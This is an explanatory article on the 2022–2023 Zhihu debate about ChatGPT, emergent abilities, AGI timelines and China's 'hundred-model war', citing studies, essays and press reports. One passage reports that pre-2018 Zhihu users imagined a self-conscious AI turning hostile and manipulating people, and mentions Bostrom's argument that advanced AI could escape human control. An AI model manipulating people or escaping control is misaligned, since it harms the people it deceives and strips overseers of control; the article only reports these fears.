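# The debate on Zhihu about ChatGPT, AGI timelines and AI risk, late 2022 to 2023

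## Zhihu and the people who wrote about AI there

Zhihu (知乎) is a Chinese question-and-answer site, similar to Quora, where users write competing answers to each other's questions. It launched in December 2010 (TechNode, 2018) and averaged 105.3 million monthly users in 2023 (Zhihu, *Annual Report 2024*, 2025). The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Engineers, students and onlookers argued on Zhihu about whether human-level AI was now near, why no Chinese company had built a chatbot like ChatGPT first, and whether AI might one day endanger humanity.

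People in this debate used its key terms loosely. "Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for a big neural network trained on broad data, and in 2023 it mostly meant a language model like the one behind ChatGPT. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though writers used different thresholds. Alignment (对齐) means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Chinese authors in 2023 often used the word only for the training that gets a model to follow instructions. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

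### How the site works

A Zhihu question stays open for years, and a popular one can draw thousands of answers. One question from May 2017 had 9,479 answers by March 2022. Readers vote answers up or down and comment on them. The site also sends questions to users whose past writing suggests they know the subject. Users can also publish articles that don't answer a particular question and collect them in a column, much like a blog.

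Zhihu's ranking uses more than the visible votes. Its TopicRank system estimates how expert each author is in each field and gives recognised experts more weight when it assesses later content in that field. A machine-learning engineer with years of well-liked answers probably starts ahead of a newcomer who makes the same argument.

Someone who opens a thread years later sees a handful of answers out of hundreds, in today's order, so an answer written after GPT-4 can appear above one written before ChatGPT. The question can be older than both, but its date is hard to establish. Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, found that Zhihu did not display when a user had posted a question, and that search engines dated the thread by its top answer.

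It can be equally hard to tell who is speaking. Many authors state a profession in their profile, but until mid-2023 they could also answer anonymously. Industry insiders had a stock phrase for this, which Nanjing Marketing Group, a marketing agency, translates as "The circle is small — I'll remain anonymous." Anonymity let employees talk about their own companies, but it also let anyone pose as an employee.

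Zhihu changed these rules during the ChatGPT debate. In April 2023 it upgraded the labels that mark an author's verified profession. On 7 July it announced that the next version of its app, due a week later, would not allow anonymous posts, as TechNode's *Chinese Q&A platform Zhihu no longer allows users to post anonymously* (2023) reported. In February an engineer at a Chinese AI lab could explain anonymously why the lab had fallen behind, but by August the engineer would have had to use an ordinary account, which Zhihu ties to a mobile phone number.

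Zhihu is also subject to censorship. In March 2018 the Beijing internet regulator ordered app stores to remove it for seven days because it had failed to clear out "illicit information". TechNode reported that Zhihu responded with tighter automated and human review and reserved the right to check comments before they appeared. Users also face pressure from one another: a graduate student told TechNode (2018) that comments at odds with the site's mainstream had brought "tons of weird attacks". This is one person's account, but vote counts do not record such attacks.

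Even so, opinion on Zhihu differed from that in the state press. *One Sentiment, Multiple Interpretations* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) compared what Zhihu users and the party newspaper *People's Daily* wrote about the United States between 2011 and 2022. Both grew more hostile, but the newspaper blamed American democracy, while Zhihu users blamed liberal elites and capitalism. Users evidently had room to form their own opinions, at least on that subject. The study does not establish how much room they had on AI.

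### Who wrote about AI before ChatGPT

Zhihu's reputation as a site for young, educated men in technology is partly accurate. In December 2020, 78.7% of its monthly users were under 30 and more than half lived in China's biggest cities, according to China Internet Watch. Women's share rose from 43.1% of monthly users then to 60.5% of active users in December 2023, by which time paid fiction had become a sizeable business for the site. The typical visitor in 2023 may have had little in common with the typical person answering a question about language models.

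The best evidence on who wrote about AI on Zhihu comes from Mao and Shi-Kupfer, who compared Zhihu with public accounts on WeChat, the messaging app on which organisations and individuals also publish articles. They searched both platforms for the Chinese equivalents of "AI ethics" and "AI morality", up to the end of 2020. The Zhihu search found 1,123 threads, the earliest from November 2014. After dropping duplicates, thin threads and irrelevant answers, they kept 372 answers, three for each of 124 questions. On WeChat they kept 395 articles. They then coded each text by hand for the author's background, overall verdict on AI, hopes, worries and recommendations.

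| Share of texts (%) | Zhihu | WeChat |
|---|---|---|
| Author: general public | 65.3 | 6.3 |
| Author: industry | 16.1 | 18.0 |
| Author: academic | 14.0 | 47.1 |
| Author: media | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Author: government or affiliated | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| Verdict: mainly risk | 38.7 | 27.1 |
| Verdict: neutral or mixed | 35.5 | 37.7 |
| Verdict: mainly benefit | 19.4 | 7.1 |
| No verdict | 6.5 | 28.1 |

Researchers wrote nearly half of the articles on WeChat but one in seven answers on Zhihu, where most of the rest came from people with no stated connection to the field. Mao and Shi-Kupfer's 65.3% for the "general public" includes authors who were anonymous or unverified, or whose profiles had no useful information. Insiders on Zhihu often hid their names, so some of that group must have been engineers. The industry share is also uncertain, because it relies on what people said about themselves. Companies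 also posted under their own names, including Microsoft, Amazon, the Chinese speech-recognition firm iFlytek and Tencent's research institute.

Zhihu authors were more willing than WeChat authors to take a side for or against AI. Those who saw mainly risk wrote of AI turning "hostile" or "evil", or "overtaking" humans. Some imagined a self-conscious strong AI, the older term for a machine with general intelligence, that would manipulate people. Such science-fiction scenarios were particularly common on Zhihu before 2018, so the fear of losing control of AI was there years before ChatGPT. It came largely from film and television. Users referred to *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror* far more readily than to research, whereas WeChat authors often cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argues that advanced AI could escape human control.

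Their share of the worries is unclear because Mao and Shi-Kupfer counted them under "concerns for humanity", a category that also covers the loss of human warmth and contact. The whole category made up 9.1% of the worries on Zhihu. Unemployment accounted for 11.7%, and lost autonomy and rising inequality for 9.4% each. Privacy, a leading concern on WeChat, made up only 2.9%.

Others were not worried by the danger. Many thought that people could control the direction of AI's development, often because of the difference between weak and strong AI, which users who knew the technology liked to stress. One user wrote in 2014 that he was not afraid, because a civilisation would probably have to move from carbon to silicon anyway if it was to last. Another, writing as a Marxist in 2019, worried about capitalists rather than machines. He thought capitalists would hold AI back to protect consumption,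 and he welcomed the idea that a society without them could let AI run its management body directly.

Most of the hopes were more modest. Authors expected AI to raise productivity and take over tedious work (11.6% mentioned social benefits of this sort), or to handle the mechanical parts of a job such as teaching while people did the rest (11.3%).

Only 14.2% of the Zhihu posts contained a recommendation, compared with 63.5% of the WeChat articles. The most common recommendation was that individuals should adapt, for instance by learning some programming. One exception was a user who, answering the 2015 question "Why should AI be kind?", argued that designers should build a society's ethical priorities into the system from the start, an idea close to what people later called alignment.

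The study's search terms skew its sample towards philosophy. It leaves out people who explained how to train a translation model or mocked a start-up's demo, because they would not have written "AI ethics". The study covers people who were already arguing about AI's effects on society, so it is a fair baseline for the later debate about risk but a poor one for the debate about China's technical position.

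### ChatGPT at second hand

OpenAI did not let people in mainland China or Hong Kong sign up for ChatGPT, and it gave no public explanation. The Chinese authorities had not blocked the service as of February 2023, according to *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home-grown options*, a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald. Gordon (2023), writing from Hong Kong in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’*, said he had not been able to try it.

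Many people still got in. They needed a foreign phone number to register and usually a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises where a user is connecting from. Jiang's *OpenAI’s latest chatbot is sending Chinese users into a frenzy* describes how they filled Chinese social media with screenshots in the first week. Several school students told the news agency AFP that they had bought foreign numbers online or used VPNs, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China's students leap Great Firewall to get homework help from ChatGPT* (2023).

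It was easier to use WeChat, where hobbyists set up dozens of bots that passed questions on to OpenAI's models. One charged 9.99 yuan, about $1.50, for 20 questions. The bots were a doubtful basis for judging ChatGPT. Reuters found that some refused politically sensitive questions that ChatGPT would answer. Until March 2023, OpenAI offered outside developers its earlier GPT-3 models but no official connection to ChatGPT, so some users were probably judging an older system. Feng reports in *ChatGPT ban* that several of the bots soon went offline, one with a notice about "violating relevant laws and regulations".

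The obstacles did little to reduce interest. Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023) counted 16 times as many discussions of ChatGPT per month on the microblogging site Weibo as of Ernie Bot, the rival from the search company Baidu, in *Last Week with ChatGPT*. In *The Absence of ChatGPT’s Presence*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that getting round the restrictions was a prominent topic in Chinese online discussion of language models, which earlier research on such communities had not recorded.

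It is unknown how many of the people answering on Zhihu had used ChatGPT themselves. Many must have relied on other people's screenshots, a WeChat bot or press reports. People share screenshots of brilliant and ridiculous replies but seldom of dull ones, so screenshots are a bad way to learn how reliable a system is, and reliability was much of what the two sides disagreed about.

The main dates, up to the end of 2023:

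- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- December 2022: Tencent, which owns WeChat, shuts several ChatGPT programs there, according to Chinese media.
- February 2023: Baidu says it will finish testing Ernie Bot in March, and Alibaba says it is testing a similar tool. More WeChat bots stop working. At around this time Zhihu's shares jump 40% in a day on speculation that its archive of answers could help to build a Chinese ChatGPT, according to Feng, in *ChatGPT users in China test AI chatbot’s limits*.
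- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Baidu presents Ernie Bot. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes the "pause letter", which asks for a six-month halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4.
- April 2023: Zhihu launches a language model of its own.
- July 2023: Zhihu announces the end of anonymous posting. Chinese regulators issue interim rules for generative AI, in force from 15 August.
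- 31 August 2023: Baidu opens Ernie Bot to the general public.
- November 2023: Zhihu's model completes its registration with the regulators.

### What survives of the debate

Zhihu is still online, and much of what people wrote there in 2023 presumably is too, but it is hard to read without an account. BestHub's *Why Zhihu Forced Login and What It Means for Users* describes how the site cuts answers short for visitors who have not logged in and blocks search engines' crawlers.

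Little of the debate is archived, either. According to Archive Team's *Zhihu*, a page kept by volunteers who preserve websites, Zhihu has blocked the Wayback Machine, the largest public archive of old web pages, since about September 2022. That was two months before ChatGPT came out, so the block covers the whole debate. In most cases nobody can check what a thread looked like in the week of GPT-4's release, which answer was at the top, or what an author has since edited. Academic collections help little. Zhang and Zhou published their code and derived data but could not share the Zhihu posts for legal reasons.

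The Zhihu posts that are still easy to find are those that someone copied elsewhere, as essays on their authors' own pages, quotations in the press and in research, or English translations such as those in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. These copies are good evidence that a person made a certain argument at a certain time, but poor evidence of how many others agreed. Translators pick what will interest their readers, and even a complete list of the top answers would reflect what the site's voters and ranking system rewarded, not the views of Zhihu's users as a whole, let alone the Chinese public.

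Deletion is the worst of these problems because nobody can estimate how much was deleted. Both writers and moderators remove answers, and later readers usually cannot tell who removed an answer or that it ever existed. If moderators were stricter with some views of AI than with others, such as criticism of Chinese companies or the government's plans, the surviving threads would show less disagreement than there had been.

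## Whether emergent abilities meant that AGI was near

The case that AGI was near relied heavily on "emergent abilities" (涌现能力), which large language models have and smaller ones appear to lack. Nobody had programmed ChatGPT to solve a word problem step by step. If it could do so only because the model was big enough, a bigger model might gain other skills nobody had planned for, perhaps even general intelligence. Sceptics thought a system built to predict the next word was only imitating intelligence, and that a larger one would imitate it better.

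### Where ChatGPT's abilities came from

Yao Fu (符尧), a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, published two essays on this question on his website in late 2022, first in English and then in Chinese. He wrote the English versions with Hao Peng and Tushar Khot at the Allen Institute for AI in the United States.

Fu, Khot and Peng (2022) finished the first essay on 20 November, ten days before ChatGPT came out, and the Chinese version on 24 December. The abilities they called emergent included complex reasoning, reasoning that draws on stored knowledge, and robustness to questions unlike the training data. In the English original, they illustrated complex reasoning with a chart of scores on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, against model size.

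Fu thought this would change how people did research. Until then, someone who wanted a program to classify film reviews, for example, would fine-tune a small model, which means training it further on examples of that task. With a large enough model, they could write a few examples into the prompt and leave the model unchanged, a method called in-context learning. Fu and colleagues admitted that large models were expensive, hard to access and possibly no better. Their essay advised other researchers on what to work on and did not forecast AGI.

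The second essay, *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源* ("Tracing the origins of GPT-3.5's abilities"; Fu, Peng and Khot, 2022), was a response to ChatGPT, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 family of models. Fu and colleagues began it on 8 December and released it three days later. They compared OpenAI's successive models to work out which stage of training had produced which ability.

| Ability | Stage of training | How sure they were |
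|---|---|---|
| Fluent writing, facts, common sense | Pretraining: predicting the next word across 300 billion words and word fragments | Sure |
| In-context learning | Pretraining | Could not explain how it arises |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Training on computer code | A hypothesis they leaned towards |
| Coping with new kinds of task | Instruction tuning: further training on instructions and good responses | A conclusion, backed by at least four papers |
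| Detailed, balanced answers; refusing some questions | Human feedback: people judge the model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | Relied on informal comparisons |

Fu and colleagues' most surprising claim was that training on code might help models reason step by step. The original GPT-3, which was not trained on code, could not do it. A later version with instruction tuning, but presumably no extra code, did it badly. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which was trained on a lot of code, did it well. Google's PaLM could do it too, although code made up only about 5% of its training data. They suggested that writing a program is similar to breaking a problem into steps.

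They were careful to call this a correlation, since code-davinci-002 also had newer training data than GPT-3, could read longer prompts and probably had a different base model. They named three models of similar size and said that comparing them might separate the effects of code and instruction tuning, but nobody had yet done so.

They were more confident that instruction tuning and human feedback unlocked abilities that a model already had. OpenAI had reported using only about 77,000 instruction examples, a tiny number compared with the pretraining data. These stages even weakened some abilities, an effect OpenAI called the "alignment tax". ChatGPT seemed to have lost nearly all its capacity for in-context learning in exchange for the ability to keep track of a conversation.

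Fu and colleagues' account of GPT-3.5 was relevant to the argument about AGI because it attributed most of what impressed people about ChatGPT to pretraining, which a company can scale up by spending more money. Even if the account was right, each increase in scale would not necessarily bring abilities as important as the last.

### Whether predicting words takes understanding

The sceptics' best-known argument is older than ChatGPT. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), a dispute about "meaning" and "understanding" came to a head in 2020 with a paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that imagined a language model as an octopus. In their story, two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and replies in the castaways' place.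 It may fool them, but Bender and Koller argue that its messages mean nothing to it because it has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut.

Zhang Junlin (张俊林), who worked on machine learning at Weibo, retold this story on Zhihu in 2023 and asked readers what they would say if the octopus were ChatGPT or GPT-4. He named the linguist Noam Chomsky and Meta's Yann LeCun among those who denied that next-word prediction could produce intelligence. OpenAI and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thought it could, and Zhang agreed with them. He had already taken their side in January in a Zhihu essay, *The Road to AGI* (通向AGI之路), but had cut a section on this question because the essay was too long and he did not have enough evidence.

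In his new answer, he borrowed an argument from Jack Rae of OpenAI that compressing data well takes intelligence. If a sender and a receiver have identical language models, the sender can transmit less data when the model predicts the next word better. A word that the model gave probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to send, so a word with a probability of one half takes one bit and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Training a language model reduces this number, so a model that gets better at prediction also gets better at compression.

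Zhang argued that very good compression requires finding the rules behind the data. The first 10,000 primes take a lot of space to write out, but the instruction "print the first 10,000 primes" is short, provided the receiver knows what a prime is. By his rough estimate, Meta's LLaMA models compressed text about 14-fold, compared with 8.7-fold for the best entry in the Hutter Prize, a compression contest. He thought the difference was probably due to deep understanding of the text.

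The mathematics is sound, but it does not support the further claim of "deep understanding", a term used without a definition. The two compression figures come from different texts. More importantly, good compression shows that a model has found regularities, but not whether they concern coconuts or only sentences about coconuts. Bender could therefore accept that the octopus compresses text very well without giving up her argument.

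ChatGPT's confident mistakes were a simpler reason for doubt. Fu and colleagues, who admired the system, found that it insisted 3,599 was prime while accepting that 3,599 = 59 × 61. They also thought that GPT-3.5 could not do strict formal reasoning, such as writing a proof in which every step had to be right, though it could sketch a proof or give a recipe for tofu pudding (pizza in the English version), where a vague step does little harm. They left open whether a language model should do strict reasoning at all, since ordinary software already does exact arithmetic.

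Some researchers thought it was too early to choose a side. Wang, a professor at University College London, wrote *UCL汪军呼吁创新* (2023) for the Chinese AI outlet Synced. In it, he asked whether emergent abilities were early signs of advanced intelligence or naive imitation of people.

Others wanted harder tests. In *如何评估机器的语言能力？* ("How to assess a machine's language ability?"), Zhan (2023), a linguist at Peking University, proposed testing whether models could plan nested structures and grasp meaning not explicit in the wording. Zhan also had models answer the models' own questions, to see whether their ability to understand matched their ability to write.

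### After GPT-4

After GPT-4 came out, a Zhihu user asked how it had changed people's research in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language. DataFunSummit's *How GPT‑4 Has Changed NLP Research* gives several of the answers in condensed English, so the wording only roughly matches the originals.

A user called sonta declared NLP dead and divided its researchers into those who believed in AGI and those who did not. The believers now saw earlier models as toys and large language models as the right path to AGI. The others found the new research dull because so much of it was engineering, and they lost their sense of purpose whenever a new GPT overtook their results. Sonta identified with the believers but was not cheerful. Sonta worked on parsing, working out the grammatical structure of sentences, and thought that pure parsing research now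 had almost no practical use.

Zheng Chujie complained that academic research was supposed to guide industry but now lagged behind it, and that papers on small models were out of date within months. An anonymous student had added some tricks to BART-base, a small model, because they could not run a large one. After comparing its output with that of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they wondered what the point of the work was, but they still had to publish to graduate. Liu Cong recommended that people with plenty of computing power study the foundations of large models, people with less fine-tune them, and people with none use them through a company's paid interface.

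These answers show how badly GPT-4 had shaken some researchers, but they are little evidence of whether AGI was near. A translation program can make a doctoral project pointless even if the program doesn't understand what it translates. Sonta, a believer, also described the non-believers' low morale more fully than their reasons.

Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, went much further in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), writing that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. They cited its ability to solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields without special prompting, often at close to human level. They had tested an early version of GPT-4, according to the technology news site The Decoder, so outsiders could not simply repeat the tests on the public version. In *超越聊天机器人，走向通用人工智能*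 ("Beyond chatbots, towards AGI", 2023), the linguist Yuan Yulin similarly called ChatGPT a cornerstone on the way to AGI, though he also covered the objections of AI experts and linguists.

Part of the disagreement was about what AGI meant, and it was hard to settle without an agreed test. If AGI meant doing most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, GPT-4 might count as an early version. Some Chinese academics also required perception and control of a body, which ruled out any chatbot.

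Forecasts of when AGI would arrive were also imprecise. On Zhihu, Zhang's *Key Technical Directions Highlighted in the GPT‑4 Report* called the next five to ten years the golden decade for developing AGI, without quite predicting that it would arrive by 2033. Some people in the industry expected it around 2026. Others cited the American futurist Ray Kurzweil's older date of 2045, but that was for the "singularity", when he expected people to merge with their technology.

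### Whether the jumps were real

People often confused two meanings of "emergence", which CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, distinguishes in its explainer *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. In the older meaning, from the study of complex systems, a system is emergent if nobody can explain it just by looking at its parts. Every large neural network is emergent in that sense. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) used a narrower definition, in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it.

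Wei and colleagues plotted models' scores against the computation used to train them. *大模型的能力涌现* ("The emergence of abilities in large models"), a set of Chinese notes on their paper, gives an example from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. GPT-3 scored close to zero until its training reached about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. Beyond those points, both improved quickly.

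Different abilities emerged at different model sizes. Architect's *Emergence in Large Language Models*, a summary of a talk at a Chinese symposium in 2023, gives thresholds of 13 billion parameters for adding three-digit numbers and 540 billion for a test of word meaning. Smaller models with more training data, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla, also showed emergent abilities. Models improved steadily with size on tasks that mainly required knowledge, and on some other tasks they got worse before they got better.

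In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University proposed that models may improve gradually and that the scoring method can make this look like a jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and scores a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

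| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 9.5 |

The average number of correct tokens rises steadily, while the all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement also looked much smoother. Real tokens are not independent, since one mistake can cause the next, but the example shows that a sharp jump in scores need not mean a sharp change inside the model.

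This doesn't make the abilities unreal. Someone adding up a bill needs every digit to be right, so a model becomes useful for this only when it gets them all right. *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, compares the jumps to ice near its melting point, which becomes drinkable after a little more heat.

The objection weakens the idea that a bigger model might suddenly be able to do almost anything. If progress is smooth on the right measure, researchers can in principle predict an ability before it appears, although they have to know which task to watch and how to score it. But smooth progress is not evidence that AGI is far away, and it may even make a forecast of AGI more credible, because there is a trend to extrapolate.

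Zhang, writing on Zhihu after Schaeffer and colleagues' paper came out, accepted that their explanation covered some cases but doubted that it covered all. He suggested, in what he called an unverified conjecture, that a model solves a complex task through a "circuit", a pathway through the network that combines many simpler concepts and operations. A small model may lack one necessary part, such as the concept of a prime number, and so fail completely. Researchers had found a circuit in the older model GPT-2 that judges which of two years is later, but that does not show that missing circuits explain the sudden jumps in ability.

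### The forecasts in late 2026

Language models have since overcome limits that Fu and colleagues listed in December 2022. GPT-3.5 could not search the internet, which models now do routinely. It could not write strict proofs either, but by late 2026 language models had produced long mathematical proofs that a computer checked step by step. This progress is evidence against the view that those failures were permanent limits of systems that learn by predicting text, though Fu and colleagues had described only the models of the time.

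The believers were right that models would become more capable, but enlarging the models was only part of the reason they did. Developers also trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and gave them tools such as search engines and proof checkers. It is hard to say how far pretraining alone would have got.

Some had expected AGI around 2026, and whether it arrived still depends on the definition. A system that proves theorems and writes software but has no body would meet some of the definitions from 2023 and fail others. In Bender and Koller's octopus argument, the octopus gives itself away when a castaway under attack from a bear asks how to build a weapon, because it cannot work out any useful advice. Bender and Koller showed that GPT-2 answered the same request badly. Language models now handle requests like this easily, so that part of the argument predicted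 their abilities poorly. Good answers alone do not settle whether a model understands its own advice.

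## Why China had not built ChatGPT, and the hundred-model war

In early 2023 people across the Chinese internet asked why China had not built ChatGPT. On 26 February the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao described two views. Some people saw ChatGPT as a leap that exposed the weakness of Chinese technology, while others thought the excitement was overdone because Chinese companies already had the techniques behind it. Most of the answers by named people that are still easy to find come from Weibo, the press and blogs, and very few come from Zhihu.

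### Whether the techniques were already known

Zhang Cheng (张诚), who heads a department at Fudan University's management school, told Wen Hui Bao that ChatGPT had a clear technical history. In March 2022 he had read OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. The paper's diagram of the training method was almost identical to the one on ChatGPT's website. Zhang therefore did not consider ChatGPT an original technology, and credited OpenAI mainly with good product design. People chatting with a bot don't demand much accuracy, so a system that was fluent but unreliable could still impress them.

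Chinese companies had plenty of large models by then, but parameter count was evidently a poor guide to how well a model could hold a conversation. Baidu had released PLATO-XL, a dialogue model with about ten billion parameters, in 2021. Alibaba had built M6, which had ten trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3, yet in February 2023 the company was still testing its chatbot on its own staff.

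Li Di, the head of the chatbot company Xiaoice, was also fairly relaxed. He said in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT* that OpenAI had gained its experience by focusing on language models for years, and that others could gain it too.

The InstructGPT paper explained how to make an existing model follow instructions, but Fu and colleagues had traced most of ChatGPT's abilities to the pretraining that came before. OpenAI had not released GPT-3 for download. Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told ChinaTalk's source that having access only through OpenAI's interface was already a bottleneck for China. According to the English summary in DataFunSummit's *How to Evaluate OpenAI's Super Conversational Model ChatGPT?*, Cao Yue similarly complained on Zhihu that Chinese researchers' difficulty in using GPT-3 was holding back progress at home.

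BestHub's *Paradigm Shifts in Large Language Model Research and Future Directions*, a summary on a repost site, puts OpenAI about two years ahead of Chinese teams and dates the gap to GPT-3 in mid-2020. Tsinghua's GLM-130B, released in August 2022, fits that estimate because it matched GPT-3's accuracy in a comparison by Stanford University. Tang Jie (唐杰), one of its developers, acknowledged a "generation gap" (代差) when he looked back at ChatGPT and GPT-4 in his 2024 slides, *GLM*.

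### What might have held China back

Many answers blamed money and the business habits it encouraged. What's on Weibo's *ChatGPT in China* reports that Jiang Ruxiang, a sociologist at Peking University, argued in a video that Chinese technology companies preferred quick applications to research that might lose money for years. They could import the basic science and adapt it. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University went further, telling a newspaper that "literally no Chinese company" was investing heavily in fundamental research.

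*What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT?*, a blog post from December 2022, suggests that Chinese firms had less profit to spend on long-term research because they sold mainly to a home market smaller than the American and European ones. They had also spent years catching up and were used to copying. An engineer with a new idea at such a firm would have to explain which customer could use it, how much money it would make, and why nobody else had thought of it. The blogger doubted that a project like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, would win approval.

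The academic habit of judging work by benchmark scores may also have mattered. Huang pointed out that InstructGPT was much better for real users but did not look very impressive on academic benchmarks, and might even have got worse on them. A lab with that habit could have read OpenAI's paper and seen little reason to follow it.

These explanations are plausible but hard to test, and some apply outside China too. Bao Yungang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote on Weibo that a project like ChatGPT needed visionary leaders, a first-rate team and a lot of money. He added that one could also ask why Stanford and MIT had not built it, as Jiang reports in *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision*. Google had not beaten OpenAI to it either.

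Others blamed the data. In an essay that Irene Zhang (2023) translated in *China's ChatGPT Fever*, the journalist Xiao Fang wrote that Chinese internet companies had filled the web with material designed to kill time, then locked much of it inside their own platforms. According to figures Xiao cited, English accounted for 60.4% of the content on the world's top ten million websites and Chinese for 1.4%. Xiao also wrote that Baidu's Plato chatbot seemed possessed by an internet troll, though Wen Hui Bao had listed a Plato model among Baidu's technical achievements.

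Some people also claimed that Chinese was too rich and complex for a language model to learn easily. The best evidence against this was that ChatGPT wrote good Chinese. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions in other languages although its instruction training was almost entirely in English, and that OpenAI did not know why. A shortage of good Chinese text was therefore less of an obstacle than Xiao feared, at least for a developer willing to also train on English.

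Chips are a weak explanation for why China was not first, because the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China only in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out. The restrictions mattered much more for whether China could catch up. Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* reports that Wu Hequan, a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said few Chinese companies had enough computing power. An undated essay on Peking University's mathematics website, *关于我国人工智能发展现状的分析和建议* ("The state of AI in China: analysis and suggestions"), also called chips a weakness that China could not fix quickly. It described the data problem as solvable and the shortage of skilled people as a greater concern. It said that China was strong in computer vision but weaker in language and reinforcement learning, and that very few people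 had mastered both algorithms and engineering.

Many Weibo users mainly blamed censorship for China's lack of a ChatGPT. One asked readers whether they would dare to use a Chinese version. Another joked that OpenAI had 500 employees, but a Chinese equivalent would need 5,000 censors. They soon had an example in ChatYuan. According to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?*, a Hangzhou company launched the chatbot on 3 February 2023 and suspended it six days later, citing a violation of the rules. Users guessed that the cause was its gloomy analysis of the Chinese economy, though the company later cited system maintenance.

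Fear of censorship could make a company slow to release a chatbot, but it explains the technical gap less convincingly, because a company could train a model privately without releasing it to the public.

### The hundred-model war

Baidu presented Ernie Bot (文心一言) on 16 March 2023. In February its chief executive, Robin Li (李彦宏), had told investors that Baidu's model would suit the Chinese language and market better than foreign ones. At the presentation, Li showed recorded demonstrations instead of using the bot live, and Baidu's shares in Hong Kong fell by as much as 10% that day. At first only invited users could try the bot.

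Other developers followed quickly. Tang's group released ChatGLM the same month, and by late May Alibaba and the surveillance company SenseTime had chatbots too. Wang Xiaochuan, who had founded the search company Sogou, started Baichuan, which was valued at $1 billion five months later. Some groups built models for a single industry. ChinAI's *GPT Medicine Beyond Imagination* reports that medicine alone soon had at least 18.

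People called the competition among China's AI models the "hundred-model war" (百模大战). Colville's *Hundred Model War* traces one of the earliest uses to a March 2023 podcast, in which an unnamed entrepreneur predicted that competition would leave only a few strong models. The phrase recalls the Hundred Regiments Offensive, a Communist campaign against the Japanese in 1940, and state media enthusiastically adopted it.

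The rush had begun before ChatGPT, however. Li and Baptista, in *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020*, give the yearly figures from a report by research institutes under China's science ministry:

| Large language models released | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 11 |
| 2021 | 30 | 30 |
| 2022 | 28 | 37 |
| 2023, to late May | 19 | 18 |

Sixty of the 79 Chinese models dated from before 2023, so China already had teams that could train large models when ChatGPT appeared. That supports the optimists, but none of those 60 models had become a ChatGPT.

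Later totals were much higher. Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) reports that the consultancy CCID counted about 130 Chinese models by July 2023, including 64 launched that year. Robin Li cited a figure of 238 for October from another organisation's report. Colville writes that there were over 300 by mid-2024, but government statisticians thought only about 100 were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT.

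The science ministry's institutes found 19 new models by late May, and CCID found 64 by July. Either Chinese developers launched 45 models in about two months, or CCID used a looser definition, so the two counts are not a reliable measure of growth. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Practical Applications of Large AI Models Launched in Beijing*, the ministry's count covered only models with more than a billion parameters.

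Most of these models were not yet open to the public. China's interim rules for generative AI, in force from 15 August 2023, covered services offered to the public in mainland China and exempted research and internal use. Providers were responsible for their systems' output, which had to respect "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion also needed a security assessment, and its provider had to register the algorithm with the regulators.

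The first eight approved models, led by Ernie Bot, reached the public that month, according to *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* by MERICS, a German research institute on China. The list later grew to 117. MERICS blames the regulations for the late start, and Baidu did wait five and a half months between presenting Ernie Bot and opening it to everyone. But the approval system also gave companies an official way to launch a chatbot, which ChatYuan's developers had lacked.

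### Competition or waste

Supporters of the rush expected the market to pick the winners. The party-owned Global Times argued in October 2023 that hundreds of models would build up China's AI infrastructure and spread the technology through industries. Another argument for duplication was that if China was short of people who understood both algorithms and engineering, dozens of teams training similar models would at least give more people experience in both.

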